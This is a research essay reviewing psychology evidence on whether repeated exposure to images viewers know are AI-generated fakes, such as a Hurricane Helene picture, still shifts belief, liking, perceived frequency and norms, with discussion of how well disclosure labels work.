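# Do images people know are fake still shift norms and expectations through repetition?

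## What would it mean for an image nobody believes to change expectations?

A known fake is an image, video or claim that depicts something that did not happen, seen by someone who knows this. Generative AI has made such fakes cheap and plentiful. The usual remedy is a label that gives the item's origin ("AI-generated") or warns that it misleads ("false"). A label can stop viewers from mistaking an invented scene for a real one. But psychologists have found that repetition alone changes how people respond to words, faces and claims, and some of those changes do not depend on belief. A picture that deceives nobody might therefore still change what people like, tolerate and think is common, if they see it or others like it often enough.

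In early October 2024, after Hurricane Helene had flooded parts of the south-eastern United States, a picture of a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy, spread on X. Amy Kremer, who represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, posted it and wrote that it was "seared into my mind". The picture was almost certainly synthetic. Travis (2024), in *Fact Check*, could find no news organisation that had published it and reported that an AI detector had found "substantial evidence of manipulation". X users attached a community note, a crowd-written notice under a post, flagging it as probably AI-made. *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (Huo, 2024) reports that some politicians then deleted their posts. Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy* reports that Kremer left hers up. "I don't know where this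 photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter," she wrote, adding that it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through".

That is not quite an admission that the picture was fake. Others went further. 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the 'Fuck It' Era of AI-Generated Slop* described people who understood that AI had made the image and did not care, because it suited their view of the government's disaster response. None of this shows that the picture changed anyone's mind, since these people may well have held that view already. But calling the picture "emblematic" changes the claim from one about a single girl to one about a kind of event. The claim becomes that many children like her exist, even if she does not, and a fact check of the picture does not test that. The repetition was also more of a kind of scene than of a single file. PolitiFact found three versions,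 with different boats and differently marked dogs. Someone who saw all three could know they were fake and still remember three scenes of a stranded girl.

### Five things a picture might change

An expectation, or prior, is how likely or common a person thinks something is before seeing the case at hand. People who worry about large numbers of AI images are worried about more than expectations in this sense. The images might change at least five different things, and evidence that they change one is weak evidence about the others.

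| What might change | What a researcher could ask someone who has seen the boat picture |
|---|---|
| Belief in the event | Did this girl really sit in this boat? |
| Liking | How warmly do you feel towards the picture, or towards the people who posted it? |
| Moral tolerance | How wrong is it for officials to leave a family waiting on a flooded street? |
| Perceived frequency | How many children did the flood strand? |
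| Perceived norms | How many people share invented disaster pictures, and how many think that is fine? |

The last row has two questions because researchers distinguish between descriptive norms, which are what people think most others do, and injunctive norms, which are what people think most others approve of. These can differ, as when someone thinks that most drivers speed but that most drivers disapprove of speeding.

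A label applies directly only to the top row. Whether it also protects the other four depends on how repetition produces its effects, particularly whether people must believe an image for repetition to affect them.

### Which effects of repetition need belief

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Participants first read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones. The effect is the difference between their ratings of the repeated and new statements. The dominant explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to perceive or understand, and people mistake this ease, called processing fluency, for a sign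 of truth.

The illusory truth effect is by definition a change in belief. If people still fully disbelieve a picture, the effect has not occurred and cannot explain any other change the picture causes. Much writing about AI propaganda nonetheless relies on it. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) defines its subject as unwanted AI-generated content that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends, and suggests that the volume of this content may strengthen the effect. If fake images could change expectations only through this effect, a label that reliably prevented belief would also prevent that change.

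The mere exposure effect, by contrast, doesn't depend on belief. People come to like repeated things more than new ones, whether or not they believe anything about them. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, required only that a person be able to perceive the thing. He began with a news story about a student who had attended a class at Oregon State University for two months inside a large black bag. The other students' attitude changed from hostility to curiosity and finally to friendship, although none of them knew who was in the bag. That is an anecdote, and two months in a classroom involve more than looking. Zajonc's experiments with nonsense words are clearer evidence, because a nonsense word asserts nothing that a person could believe or disbelieve. Knowing that a picture is fake therefore gives no obvious protection against the effect. But a person can grow fond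 of a picture without growing fond of what it depicts, so it remains uncertain how far the liking extends.

Availability is the idea closest to the worry about expectations. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. The shortcut usually works because frequent things tend to be easier to recall, but it fails when something other than real frequency makes examples easy to recall.

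Tversky and Kahneman thought an invented example could change expectations. They remarked that many readers must have felt that accidental nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film that vividly portrayed one. Viewers know the war didn't happen, so the film is a known fake in the sense used here. But Tversky and Kahneman were appealing to readers' experience, and their paper contains no experiment on this effect.

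Availability thus depends on people remembering an example, whether or not they believe it. But it affects their beliefs about how common such things are, so an image nobody believes could still leave people with a false picture of the world. They can guard against this by remembering that the example was invented and leaving it out of their estimate. That takes source memory, which is memory of where an item came from, including whether it carried a label. People who recall the stranded girl but forget the community note can no longer discount the image.

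### When and how people learn that something is fake

Viewers may learn that an image is fake when they first see it or only later, and there is no reason to expect the same result in both cases. If the picture already carries a label, they can discount it as they look. People who saw the Helene picture before the community note was added had already reacted to it, so the correction had to undo that reaction. A correction may not undo all of it. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for the way information keeps affecting people's judgement after they accept that it is false.

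Viewers may also recognize a fake from its content. Pursuit's *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* describes 2026 videos that show Donald Trump and his circle as Lego figures committing war crimes. Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* quotes Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda at Georgetown University, on images where "no one is fooled", such as a video of Trump dumping excrement on protesters from a fighter jet. In 2024, technical errors also exposed fakes, such as a malformed hand in one version of the Helene girl. By 2026, DiResta told Mother Jones, people could hardly tell AI-made photographs from real ones by eye. Fakes are now obvious mostly when they are absurd. An ordinary scene, such as a tidy kitchen or a crowded street, offers no such clue, so viewers depend on being told it is fake. Ordinary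 scenes are presumably the ones that matter most for a sense of what is normal.

Experiments also differ in how they alert participants to falsehoods. Ye and colleagues coded separately whether participants were warned before they first saw the statements, warned just before they judged them, or given a cue about whether each statement was true or false. A general warning that some items are false leaves people guessing about each one. They know that a particular item is fake only if it is labeled as fake or its content makes that obvious.

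"AI-made" and "false" are also different properties. In an example from Mother Jones, a genuine photograph of a fire in the Amazon becomes misleading when a caption places it in Los Angeles. An AI-made picture of a flooded street can illustrate a true report that the street flooded. Some images mix real and false content. In the winter of 2025–26, the White House published a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong's real arrest, altered to show her in tears. An "altered" label would have been accurate, but viewers would still have had to guess which part to disregard.

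Kremer's defence has some force on this point, because people in the flooded areas were living through trauma and pain even though the picture was invented. But the picture is not evidence of their suffering.

### What the picture should do to a rational viewer

A picture is evidence for an event only if it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it did not. Suppose a hurricane hits 100 towns, and in 20 of them rescuers fail to reach stranded families for a day. For a viewer who knows this, the starting probability that it happened in a particular town is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

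Now suppose that people post AI-made pictures of stranded children about nine towns in every ten, whatever happened there. Such pictures will exist for 18 of the 20 towns where rescuers failed and for 72 of the 80 where they did not. Of the 90 towns with a picture, 18 had a failed rescue, which is again 20%. Seeing the picture should change nothing. In general:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the picture if the event happened ÷ chance of the picture if it did not)

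For the AI-made picture, the fraction is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1. Each further picture made the same way, regardless of whether a rescue failed, also multiplies the odds by 1, so even fifty leave them unchanged. By contrast, if a genuine press photograph existed for 10 of the 20 towns with a failed rescue and, through some mix-up, for 2 of the other 80, then 10 of the 12 towns with a photograph would have had a failed rescue. Seeing a photograph should therefore raise the probability from 20% to 83%.

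This benchmark has limits because people sometimes make fakes in response to real events. If people made AI pictures for 18 of the 20 towns where rescuers failed but only 36 of the other 80, a picture of a town would raise the probability that rescuers had failed there from one in five to one in three, and a viewer would be right to take some notice of it. Repetition can also be informative. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that believing repeated statements more makes people more accurate when their source is credible but occasionally wrong. That defence does not extend to pictures that viewers know are made up, but it does mean that people may bring to fakes a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

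Norms are a different kind of exception. If thousands of people share a picture they know to be fake, a viewer who concludes that sharing such pictures is common has good evidence and has made no mistake. For liking, there is no correct answer to compare with. Moral tolerance is harder to classify, though it is hard to see why leaving a family on a flooded street should become less wrong because someone has seen five invented pictures of it.

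### How large is an effect?

Psychologists usually report the size of a shift as d or g, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. The two are nearly the same, but g corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Ye and colleagues put the illusory truth effect at g = 0.37. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be a gap of about 7 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

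The numbers are a better guide to the size of the effect than the verbal labels, which are loose. Ye and colleagues call 0.37 small, while Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, call earlier estimates of 0.39 and 0.50 medium.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test of the worry would meet four conditions. Few studies meet all four, so the sections below list which ones each study meets.

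1. Fakeness known at judgement. Participants know that the item is fake at the moment they answer. A label they have since forgotten does not count.
2. Repetition varied. Some items, or some kinds of scene, appear more often than others. Without this, a shift might come from seeing the thing at all.
3. Images used. The materials are pictures or video. Results from written statements may carry over, but someone has to check.
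4. Outcome broader than the item. The question concerns something beyond the picture itself, such as how common the event is or what most people approve of.

A study of the Helene picture could meet all four. Researchers would show some participants one clearly labelled AI picture of stranded children and show others twenty. They would then check that everyone still knew the pictures were fake, and ask how many families the real flood had stranded. If the group that saw twenty gave higher estimates, repeated exposure to pictures they knew were fake would have shifted their expectations.

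Tversky and Kahneman's remark about the nuclear war film has three of these ingredients, all but repetition, but no measurements accompany it. Research on the illusory truth effect has many measurements and routinely varies repetition. However, most of the studies use trivia statements, as Henderson and colleagues note, and participants judge only whether the statement itself is true.

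## Does repetition make a claim seem truer when people are told it is false?

When people are clearly told that a claim is false, repetition usually doesn't make it seem truer, at least while they remember being told. If the label is vaguer, or they have forgotten it by the time they judge the claim, much of the usual effect of repetition can remain. Nearly all of the evidence concerns written claims, so it applies to images only to the extent that repetition works on both through the same mechanism.

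### The standard experiment

Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, ran a typical version. They recruited Americans online, most of whom accepted climate science, and told them they would see some trivia. Each participant saw 16 claims, one at a time, for eight seconds each. Four matched the views of climate scientists, four matched the views of climate sceptics, and eight were about the weather. For the next 15 minutes participants read a passage about bread and worked on visual puzzles. Finally they rated the truth of 32 claims, half of which they had seen before, on a six-point scale. The repeated claims varied between participants, so differences between the claims themselves could not explain a gap in ratings between old and new ones.

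In two experiments by Jiang and colleagues, people who accepted climate science gave sceptical claims higher truth ratings if they had seen them once before, by about 0.5 points in the first experiment and about 0.6 in the second. So repetition can make a claim seem truer even to people who are not inclined to agree with it. But people can disagree with a claim without knowing that it is false. The researchers didn't tell participants which claims were false, and half of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were true.

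To study disclosure, researchers add a cue when participants first encounter a claim, such as the word "false" beside it or a speaker described as a liar. Participants later rate the claim, usually without the cue, among claims they have never seen. Someone who remembers the cue should rate the old claim as less true than a new one, because they have no information about whether the new one is true. A score of zero, where old and new claims get equal ratings, may therefore mean that repetition had no effect, or that it raised the ratings and the cue lowered them by the same amount.

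### What disclosure does on average

Ye and colleagues pooled 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants, published between 1977 and 2025. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as would be expected if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Ye and colleagues therefore estimated the average effect that studies with no sampling error would find, which was g = 0.37 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). The average was 0.17 for news headlines styled as social media posts, compared with 0.41 for ordinary statements. They suggest that the format may make readers wary, and that researchers studying headlines did not always choose claims of uncertain truth.

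These averages are less certain than one would expect from the number of studies. Henderson and colleagues, who mapped the same literature in 2021, abandoned a planned meta-analysis because too many papers left out the necessary statistics. Ye and colleagues completed theirs by estimating the missing statistics, including standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effects. The average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they made these estimates, so the effect's existence is not in doubt. The breakdowns by type of cue are based on far fewer studies.

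| Cue when participants first met the claim | Example | g | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Any cue of falsity | | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| Delayed feedback | Corrections at the end of the first phase | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 | 7 |
| Immediate feedback | A correction straight after the claim | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 | 2 |
| Unreliable source | "Everything the women say is false" | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 | 16 |
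| Doubtful wording | "It is unlikely that..." | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 | 7 |
| False label | "Disputed by a third-party fact-checker" | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 | 5 |

People rated repeated claims as truer than new ones when they had no cue about accuracy, but as slightly less true when a cue marked the claims as false. This supports disclosure and counts against the idea that naming a falsehood to correct it tends to entrench it.

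The last row comes closest to the notices that platforms attach to posts. Ye and colleagues write that false labels "showed no reliable effect", with a g of 0.04. Here g measures the repetition effect itself, so the result means that participants rated labelled claims about as true as new ones and repetition brought no detectable gain. It does not mean that the labels failed. The estimate is very imprecise, with an interval that runs from a modest reversal to an effect about as large as the overall average.

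The estimates for four of the five types of cue are far below the pooled figure of −0.18, too far for five label effects to balance them, so the figures for the separate types probably come from a model with different adjustments. If those figures are changes from the no-cue baseline, the 0.04 for labels would mean that labels left the repetition effect intact. Ye and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and five effects are too few to settle the matter on either reading. The individual experiments on labels are more informative.

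The table also covers only cues that people had to remember. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that displayed a cue during the final rating, and studies in which participants saw a claim more than once before rating it. Their averages therefore cannot show the effect of a label that stays in view, or of seeing a labelled claim many times.

### Why familiarity can outlast the label

*Judging Truth*, a review of this research, describes three ways people judge whether a claim is true. They assume that most claims are true, they treat feelings, such as how easy the claim is to process, as evidence, and they sometimes check the claim against facts and sources in memory. Labeling a claim false helps only if people do this checking.

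According to the fluency account, people mistake how easily they process a repeated claim for a sign that it is true. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite supporting experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easy to read or the speech easy to follow, even without repetition. However, *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) notes that experiments with other sources of ease, such as stronger visual contrast, have had mixed results.

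The referential account explains the effect by changes in the links between concepts. Someone who reads that the zipper was invented in Norway connects "zipper" with "Norway", and a second reading strengthens the connection. The statement then becomes more coherent and seems truer. On this account, the wording can change between repetitions as long as the meaning stays the same. Ye and colleagues found no sign that paraphrase weakens the effect. The average effect was 0.63 for paraphrased claims and 0.36 for exact repeats, a difference that was not statistically significant. The accounts are compatible, since stronger links may make a repeated claim easier to process.

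On either account, a claim can still seem familiar, with its wording feeling easy or its parts seeming to belong together, even if the person doesn't recall the red tag that marked it as false. Recalling the tag takes source memory, which is fragile.

Begg, Anas and Farinacci tested this separation in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (1992), whose design Pennycook, Cannon and Rand describe in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018). Participants read statements attributed to men and women, and learned that all the men, or all the women, were lying. When they later rated statements without names attached, they judged the ones they had already read to be truer than new ones, even if a liar had made them. Participants who had forgotten that a statement came from a liar still found it familiar but no longer had that reason to reject it.

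The 16 effects for unreliable sources in the meta-analysis average −0.73, in the opposite direction to this result. Ye and colleagues suggest that the benefit of such cues may depend on whether participants recall them when they judge, which would fit both findings. Begg's participants also had to match each name to a rule about who was lying, whereas a label directly marks the claim to doubt.

People may not use what they know when they judge a claim. Fazio and colleagues (2015) showed participants claims that contradicted common knowledge, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which re-analyses one of their experiments, describes 39 people judging 176 statements as true or false. Half of the statements were about familiar facts and half about obscure ones, and participants had seen half of all the statements before. Repetition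 made false statements seem truer even to people who could later give the correct answer. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people may first judge a statement by how easy it is to process, and consult their knowledge only when that doesn't help them decide. If so, a person could know that a picture is synthetic and still answer a quick question as though they didn't.

### Labels that disappear before people judge

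Pennycook and colleagues ran the best-known test of a platform's label. In January and February 2017 they showed 949 Americans six real and six invented headlines in the format of Facebook posts, each with a photograph. For half of the participants, every invented headline carried Facebook's tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants said whether they would share each story, then spent about a minute answering questions about themselves. Finally, they rated the accuracy of these 12 headlines and 12 new ones, all shown without tags, on a four-point scale.

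Participants noticed the tags saying that fact-checkers disputed a story, and those who saw them were willing to share 24% of the invented stories, compared with 35% in the other group. Yet repetition raised the perceived accuracy of invented headlines by almost the same amount with the tags (d = 0.23) as without them (d = 0.26). The tags lowered accuracy ratings for both repeated and new invented headlines, so participants may have become warier in general without keeping track of which stories were disputed.

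Repetition made the invented headlines seem slightly more accurate, but most people still disbelieved them. Across both groups, the headlines' average rating rose from 1.65 to 1.77, where 2 meant "not very accurate". The number of people who, on average, rated the headlines as accurate rose from 38 to 73 out of 949, or from about 4% to 8%.

In a second experiment, with 940 people, tags worked better than the paper's summary suggests. Among headlines that participants had not seen before the study, repetition raised ratings by d = 0.14 with the tag and 0.25 without it. Pennycook and colleagues had also committed in advance to analyzing all the headlines, including those that participants already knew. In that analysis, the gain was 0.24 for untagged headlines and only 0.06 for tagged ones, a gain that chance could easily explain. The effect of repetition was reliably smaller in the group that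 saw tags. They suspect that people who already knew a story found it easier to remember the warning about it. Their conclusion that tagging is not an effective solution fits the first experiment better than the second.

The label's wording may matter as well. "Disputed" means that people disagree about a claim, so readers may side with either party. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which the "disputed" label had little impact, but more explicit labels, such as "false", eliminated the repetition effect.

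The label "AI-generated" is different again, because it gives only an image's origin, and viewers have to infer what that means for its content. The closest label to it in these studies is "Advertising". In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) had 527 people read 60 claims about products from invented brands, without rating them. Some claims had a bright red "Advertising" label and frame, some had a blue "Study" label, and some had no source. Participants then solved ten arithmetic problems, which took most of them under a minute. Finally, they saw the claims again in plain black text, mixed with 60 new ones, and rated how true each was.

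Repeated claims seemed truer than new ones, however they had been labeled. Participants rated repeated claims that had been labeled as advertisements lower than other repeated claims, but the difference was tiny and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). It also made no difference whether advertisements had made up 20% or 60% of the claims, so reading mostly advertising did not make people more suspicious of claims that felt familiar.

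In a second experiment, 519 other people rated the claims for truth during the first viewing, with the labels still on screen. They gave claims labeled "Advertising" lower ratings than the rest, so people understood what the label implied when they could see it. In the first experiment, the label had almost no effect on ratings within minutes of leaving the screen.

People can also treat familiarity as a reason to disbelieve a claim if they have a simple enough rule. Bell and colleagues describe work by Unkelbach and Stahl, who told participants that every statement from the first phase was false, so participants could reject the statements they found familiar. Social media users have no such rule, because their feeds mix true posts with false ones and synthetic pictures with photographs.

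Content can also be so absurd that people recognize it as false every time they see it. Pennycook and colleagues had 409 people rate statements such as "The earth is a perfect square" on a six-point scale, and repetition raised the average rating only from 1.11 to 1.13. A small effect would be hard to see with ratings this close to the bottom of the scale, and Hassan and Barber cite later work by Fazio and colleagues that found one for highly implausible statements. Repetition probably adds little to belief in an absurd fake, but this doesn't apply to a plausible one, such as an invented picture of an ordinary street.

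### Warnings and early judgements

A general warning that some claims are false appears to reduce the repetition effect much less than a cue about a particular claim does. In the meta-analysis, the effect was 0.34 with a general warning before the first viewing and 0.44 without one, but this difference disappeared once Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. A warning just before the final rating made almost no difference (0.38 with it, 0.37 without).

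Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, found that warnings before the first viewing did reduce the effect. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* describes a later experiment in which students who learned of possible falsehoods before reading also showed a smaller effect than those who learned only before the final rating. Direct comparisons like these deserve more weight than a comparison across studies that differ in many other ways, particularly as Ye and colleagues could not tell for 162 of the 366 effects whether participants had received an early warning. Ye and colleagues also point out that many researchers ask for truth ratings when participants first see the claims, which makes people wary anyway.

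Jalbert and colleagues note that experimenters often warn participants that some statements will be false, a warning people rarely get in everyday life. Laboratory estimates may therefore understate how much repetition makes claims seem truer to people who don't expect falsehoods.

Asking people to judge truth when they first see a claim reduces the repetition effect more dependably. The average effect was 0.10 when participants did this, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found the same pattern for news headlines in two experiments with 575 people. Seeing a headline earlier raised its perceived accuracy for people who had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not for those who had first rated how truthful they were. Bell and colleagues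 also found no repetition effect in their second experiment, in which everyone rated truth at the start.

This is probably because people who have judged a claim can remember their judgment later, while people who only read it have just its familiarity to go on. Bell and colleagues found some support for this, as former advertisements were still rated slightly lower when participants had judged them when they first saw them. Social media users mostly scroll through posts looking for something interesting or funny, which is closer to the condition in which repetition made claims seem truer.

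### More repetitions and longer delays

Most experiments repeat a claim once. Hassan and Barber showed 57 people claims up to 27 times, in a session that lasted over an hour, and a week later asked them to rate how true the claims were. On a six-point scale, new claims averaged 3.64. One earlier viewing raised this to 4.26, nine to 4.78, and 27 to 4.87. The first viewing added 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. A logarithmic curve fits these ratings better than a straight line, so each doubling of the number of viewings adds roughly the same amount.

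All of these claims were true and none had a label, so the experiment cannot show whether a label would still have an effect after 27 viewings. It does suggest that seeing an invented claim for the fiftieth time adds little, at least to belief in that claim. Very frequent repetition can also make people suspicious. In a study by Koch and Zerback, which Hassan and Barber describe, readers met one sentence up to seven times in a newspaper interview, and the repetition made some of them think the speaker was trying to persuade them.

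Only the one-week follow-up by Pennycook and colleagues combined a label with more than one earlier viewing. In the group that had seen labels, ratings of invented headlines rose from 1.60 for new ones to 1.63 after one viewing and 1.67 after two, a very small trend on the edge of statistical significance. Only the headlines seen twice had ever carried a label, and only at the first viewing.

The effect of familiarity fades over time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had 567 people sort 64 trivia statements by topic, then tested them on a different quarter of the statements immediately and after a day, a week and a month. On a seven-point scale, people rated repeated statements truer than new ones by 0.68, 0.39, 0.27 and 0.14 points. The effect of a single viewing was still detectable after a month, at about a fifth of its original size.

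Henderson and colleagues found that the effect of repetition shrank over time. They note that an older theory predicts it should grow, as people forget where they read a claim and come to credit it to a better source. But their participants saw no labels or warnings, so they had no discrediting information to forget. When a claim is labelled false, memories of the claim and the label both fade, and the result depends on which fades faster.

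### When disclosure cancels the effect and when it wears off

A simple calculation makes this race easier to follow. Suppose that people who remember the label rate a claim one point lower than a new one, and people who have forgotten it show the ordinary gain from repetition. The two groups cancel out when

share who remember the label = gain ÷ (gain + 1)

With the gains that Henderson and colleagues measured, the break-even shares are as follows.

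| Time since first viewing | Gain from repetition (points) | Share who must remember the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 40% |
| One day | 0.39 | 28% |
| One week | 0.27 | 21% |
| One month | 0.14 | 12% |

The one-point drop is an assumption, and the real drop will depend on the label. "False" should lower ratings more than "Advertising". The table shows why a label can lower the average rating even when most people forget it, and why an average effect of zero can hide some people who reject the claim and others who have begun to believe it. Forgetting the label also doesn't always make a repeated claim seem truer than a new one. The repeated claim is still rated less true on average if 30% of people remember the label after a week, but truer if only 10% do.

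Few researchers have followed people long enough to see which happens. The clearest evidence comes from Nadarevic and Erdfelder, who asked participants to judge whether statements were true when they first saw them. Henderson and colleagues report that this study found no repetition effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week. Participants had evidently forgotten their own judgements faster than the statements lost their familiarity. The study didn't test labels, but people are unlikely to remember a label someone else supplies better than a judgement they made themselves.

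It is uncertain how far these findings apply to labelled pictures. All of these researchers varied repetition, but they asked participants only whether the claim was true, not how common such events are. Neither Pennycook and colleagues nor Bell and colleagues checked whether participants still remembered the labels at the final rating, so participants may not have known the claims were fake when they judged them. The Facebook headlines came with photographs, but participants rated the words. Whether repetition makes the pictures more believable and whether it makes sharing a plainly labelled falsehood seem less wrong are separate questions.

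Labels could also work better on platforms than in these experiments, where people saw a label once and then met the claim without it. A platform can show its label every time a picture appears, so that each repetition refreshes the memory of both the label and the picture. But a screenshot or a re-upload can remove the label, and people who see the copy are then like Pennycook's participants, looking at something familiar without its label.

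## Does repetition make pictures more believable or better liked?

Repetition makes images seem more real to viewers who don't know which ones are fake. Researchers have hardly studied images that viewers know are fake, but the closest experiment suggests that many people soon forget what they have learned. Liking doesn't depend on belief, so there is no obvious reason a label would stop repetition from increasing it. Disclosing that AI made a picture lowers some ratings slightly, but nobody appears to have tested whether this cancels the increase from repetition.

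### Repeated images without labels

The most direct evidence on believability comes from *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?* (Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues, 2026). It is a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the results existed. Participants first saw genuine and AI-generated images. Later they saw some of these again, mixed with new ones, and judged how credible each was. They rated repeated images as more credible than new ones, whether genuine or AI-generated. The effect varied little from one image to another, so a few unusual images cannot explain it.

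In Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, participants had to judge whether each image showed a real object or event, so labeling the fakes would have given away the answer. The experiment therefore shows that repetition works on fakes that viewers have to detect for themselves, but not that it works on known fakes. Grinfeld and colleagues varied the repetition of images but asked only about the images themselves.

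Repetition had a larger effect on participants who generally gave low credibility ratings, so general suspicion did not protect people from it. The university suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. Another possible explanation is that people who rate most images near the top of the scale have little room to rate repeated ones higher.

The university also describes the study as the first to show the "mere exposure effect" for images. That term usually refers to liking, and Zajonc showed the effect with photographs in 1968. The new result is closer to the illusory truth effect, although the two are hard to separate. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that most studies of illusory truth do not test whether repetition affects truth ratings in particular. People who rate a repeated image as more credible may think it more likely to be real, or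 they may just like it more.

Saifuddin Ahmed and colleagues studied fakes that people had seen in their feeds. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes their survey of 8,070 people in eight countries, who watched viral deepfakes of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise. People who had seen a video before the study were more likely to believe its claim. The difference was larger among those who got their news mainly from social media.

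The survey cannot show that seeing the videos caused people to believe them, as the word "makes" in the title implies. The researchers did not decide who saw the videos beforehand, and people who follow accounts that spread such claims are probably more likely both to see the videos and to believe them. Someone who finds a claim convincing may also remember the video better, or wrongly think they have seen it before. The survey does show that the pattern holds outside the laboratory for real viral fakes, in countries as different as Vietnam and the United States. But it compared people by whether they had seen a video, and some of those who had may have known it was fake.

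### Repeated videos after feedback

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, came closer to testing known fakes. They asked 110 people to judge whether each of 40 videos was real or fake. Half were fake, and participants saw the correct answer after each judgment. They then judged the same videos again in a new order, and repeated the procedure with a second set of 40.

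The feedback seems to have helped, but less than one might expect. Even after an explicit correction for every video, participants in both sets took 39% of the fakes for real on the second viewing, down from 49% in the first set and 53% in the second. Nearly a fifth of the answers that were right the first time were wrong the second time.

Participants also called about a quarter of the real videos fake, and this share barely changed. If they had remembered the feedback, both kinds of error should have fallen. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that participants may partly have become more willing to answer "fake". No group watched the videos twice without feedback, so the researchers could not tell whether repetition was making the fakes more convincing while the feedback made them less so. Remembering 40 answers is also harder than reading a label that stays beside a picture. Still, the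 study shows that people can easily fail to recognize a fake they have already been told about.

### Pictures that help a claim without proving it

A picture can make a claim seem truer even if it is no evidence for the claim. Suppose a quiz states that violins once had silk strings, next to a photograph of a modern violin. The photograph doesn't show what older strings were made of. Yet Newman and colleagues reported in 2012 that such photographs, which psychologists call nonprobative, make people more inclined to accept a claim. They named this effect "truthiness". The usual explanation is that a picture makes the claim easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth, as they do with the ease of processing that repetition produces. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) cites similar findings for news, where adding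 images made both true and false headlines seem more accurate.

A label may not prevent this. An AI-made picture of a violin helps people imagine a violin about as well as a photograph does, and the label "AI-generated" describes the picture, not the claim about silk.

But the effect may be too fragile to matter much in a social media feed. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports four experiments that combined pictures that gave no evidence for the statements with repetition and more or less credible sources. Repetition and source credibility reliably changed how true people thought the statements were, while the pictures had no significant effect. One explanation the paper offers is that such pictures matter only when people have no other information to judge by, which is rare on social media.

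Pictures that look like evidence are a different case because their effect depends on people taking them for records of the event. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* describes an experiment in which people believed false headlines more when the accompanying AI images were realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence. A label should weaken this effect, at least while people remember the label.

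### Liking does not need belief

Zajonc tested the mere exposure effect on faces as well as nonsense words. He showed 72 students yearbook photographs of men from another university for two seconds at a time. Some faces appeared once and others up to 25 times. The students then rated how much they might like each man, including two they had never seen. Nine of the 12 faces received higher ratings from students who had seen them at least five times than from those who had seen them at most twice.

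Zajonc argued that liking grows with the logarithm of the number of viewings, as truth ratings did in Hassan and Barber's experiment. A few more viewings therefore make little difference to something people have already seen a thousand times, which may be the case for ordinary scenes. Repeating an invented picture of a kitchen could make people like that new picture more without changing how they feel about kitchens, because they have already seen so many.

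However, increased liking can extend beyond the pictures people have seen. In research on racial prejudice, people who had seen faces of another race came to like other strangers of that race more. This effect is much closer to the worry about AI images than increased liking for a single picture is, but the participants had no reason to think the faces were fake.

Liking does not rise forever. Montoya and colleagues (2017) combined 268 estimates of how ratings change with repetition, from 81 articles, and found that a curve that rises and then falls described the results for visual material. Such a curve has the form

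liking after *n* viewings = *a* + *b* × *n* − *c* × *n*²

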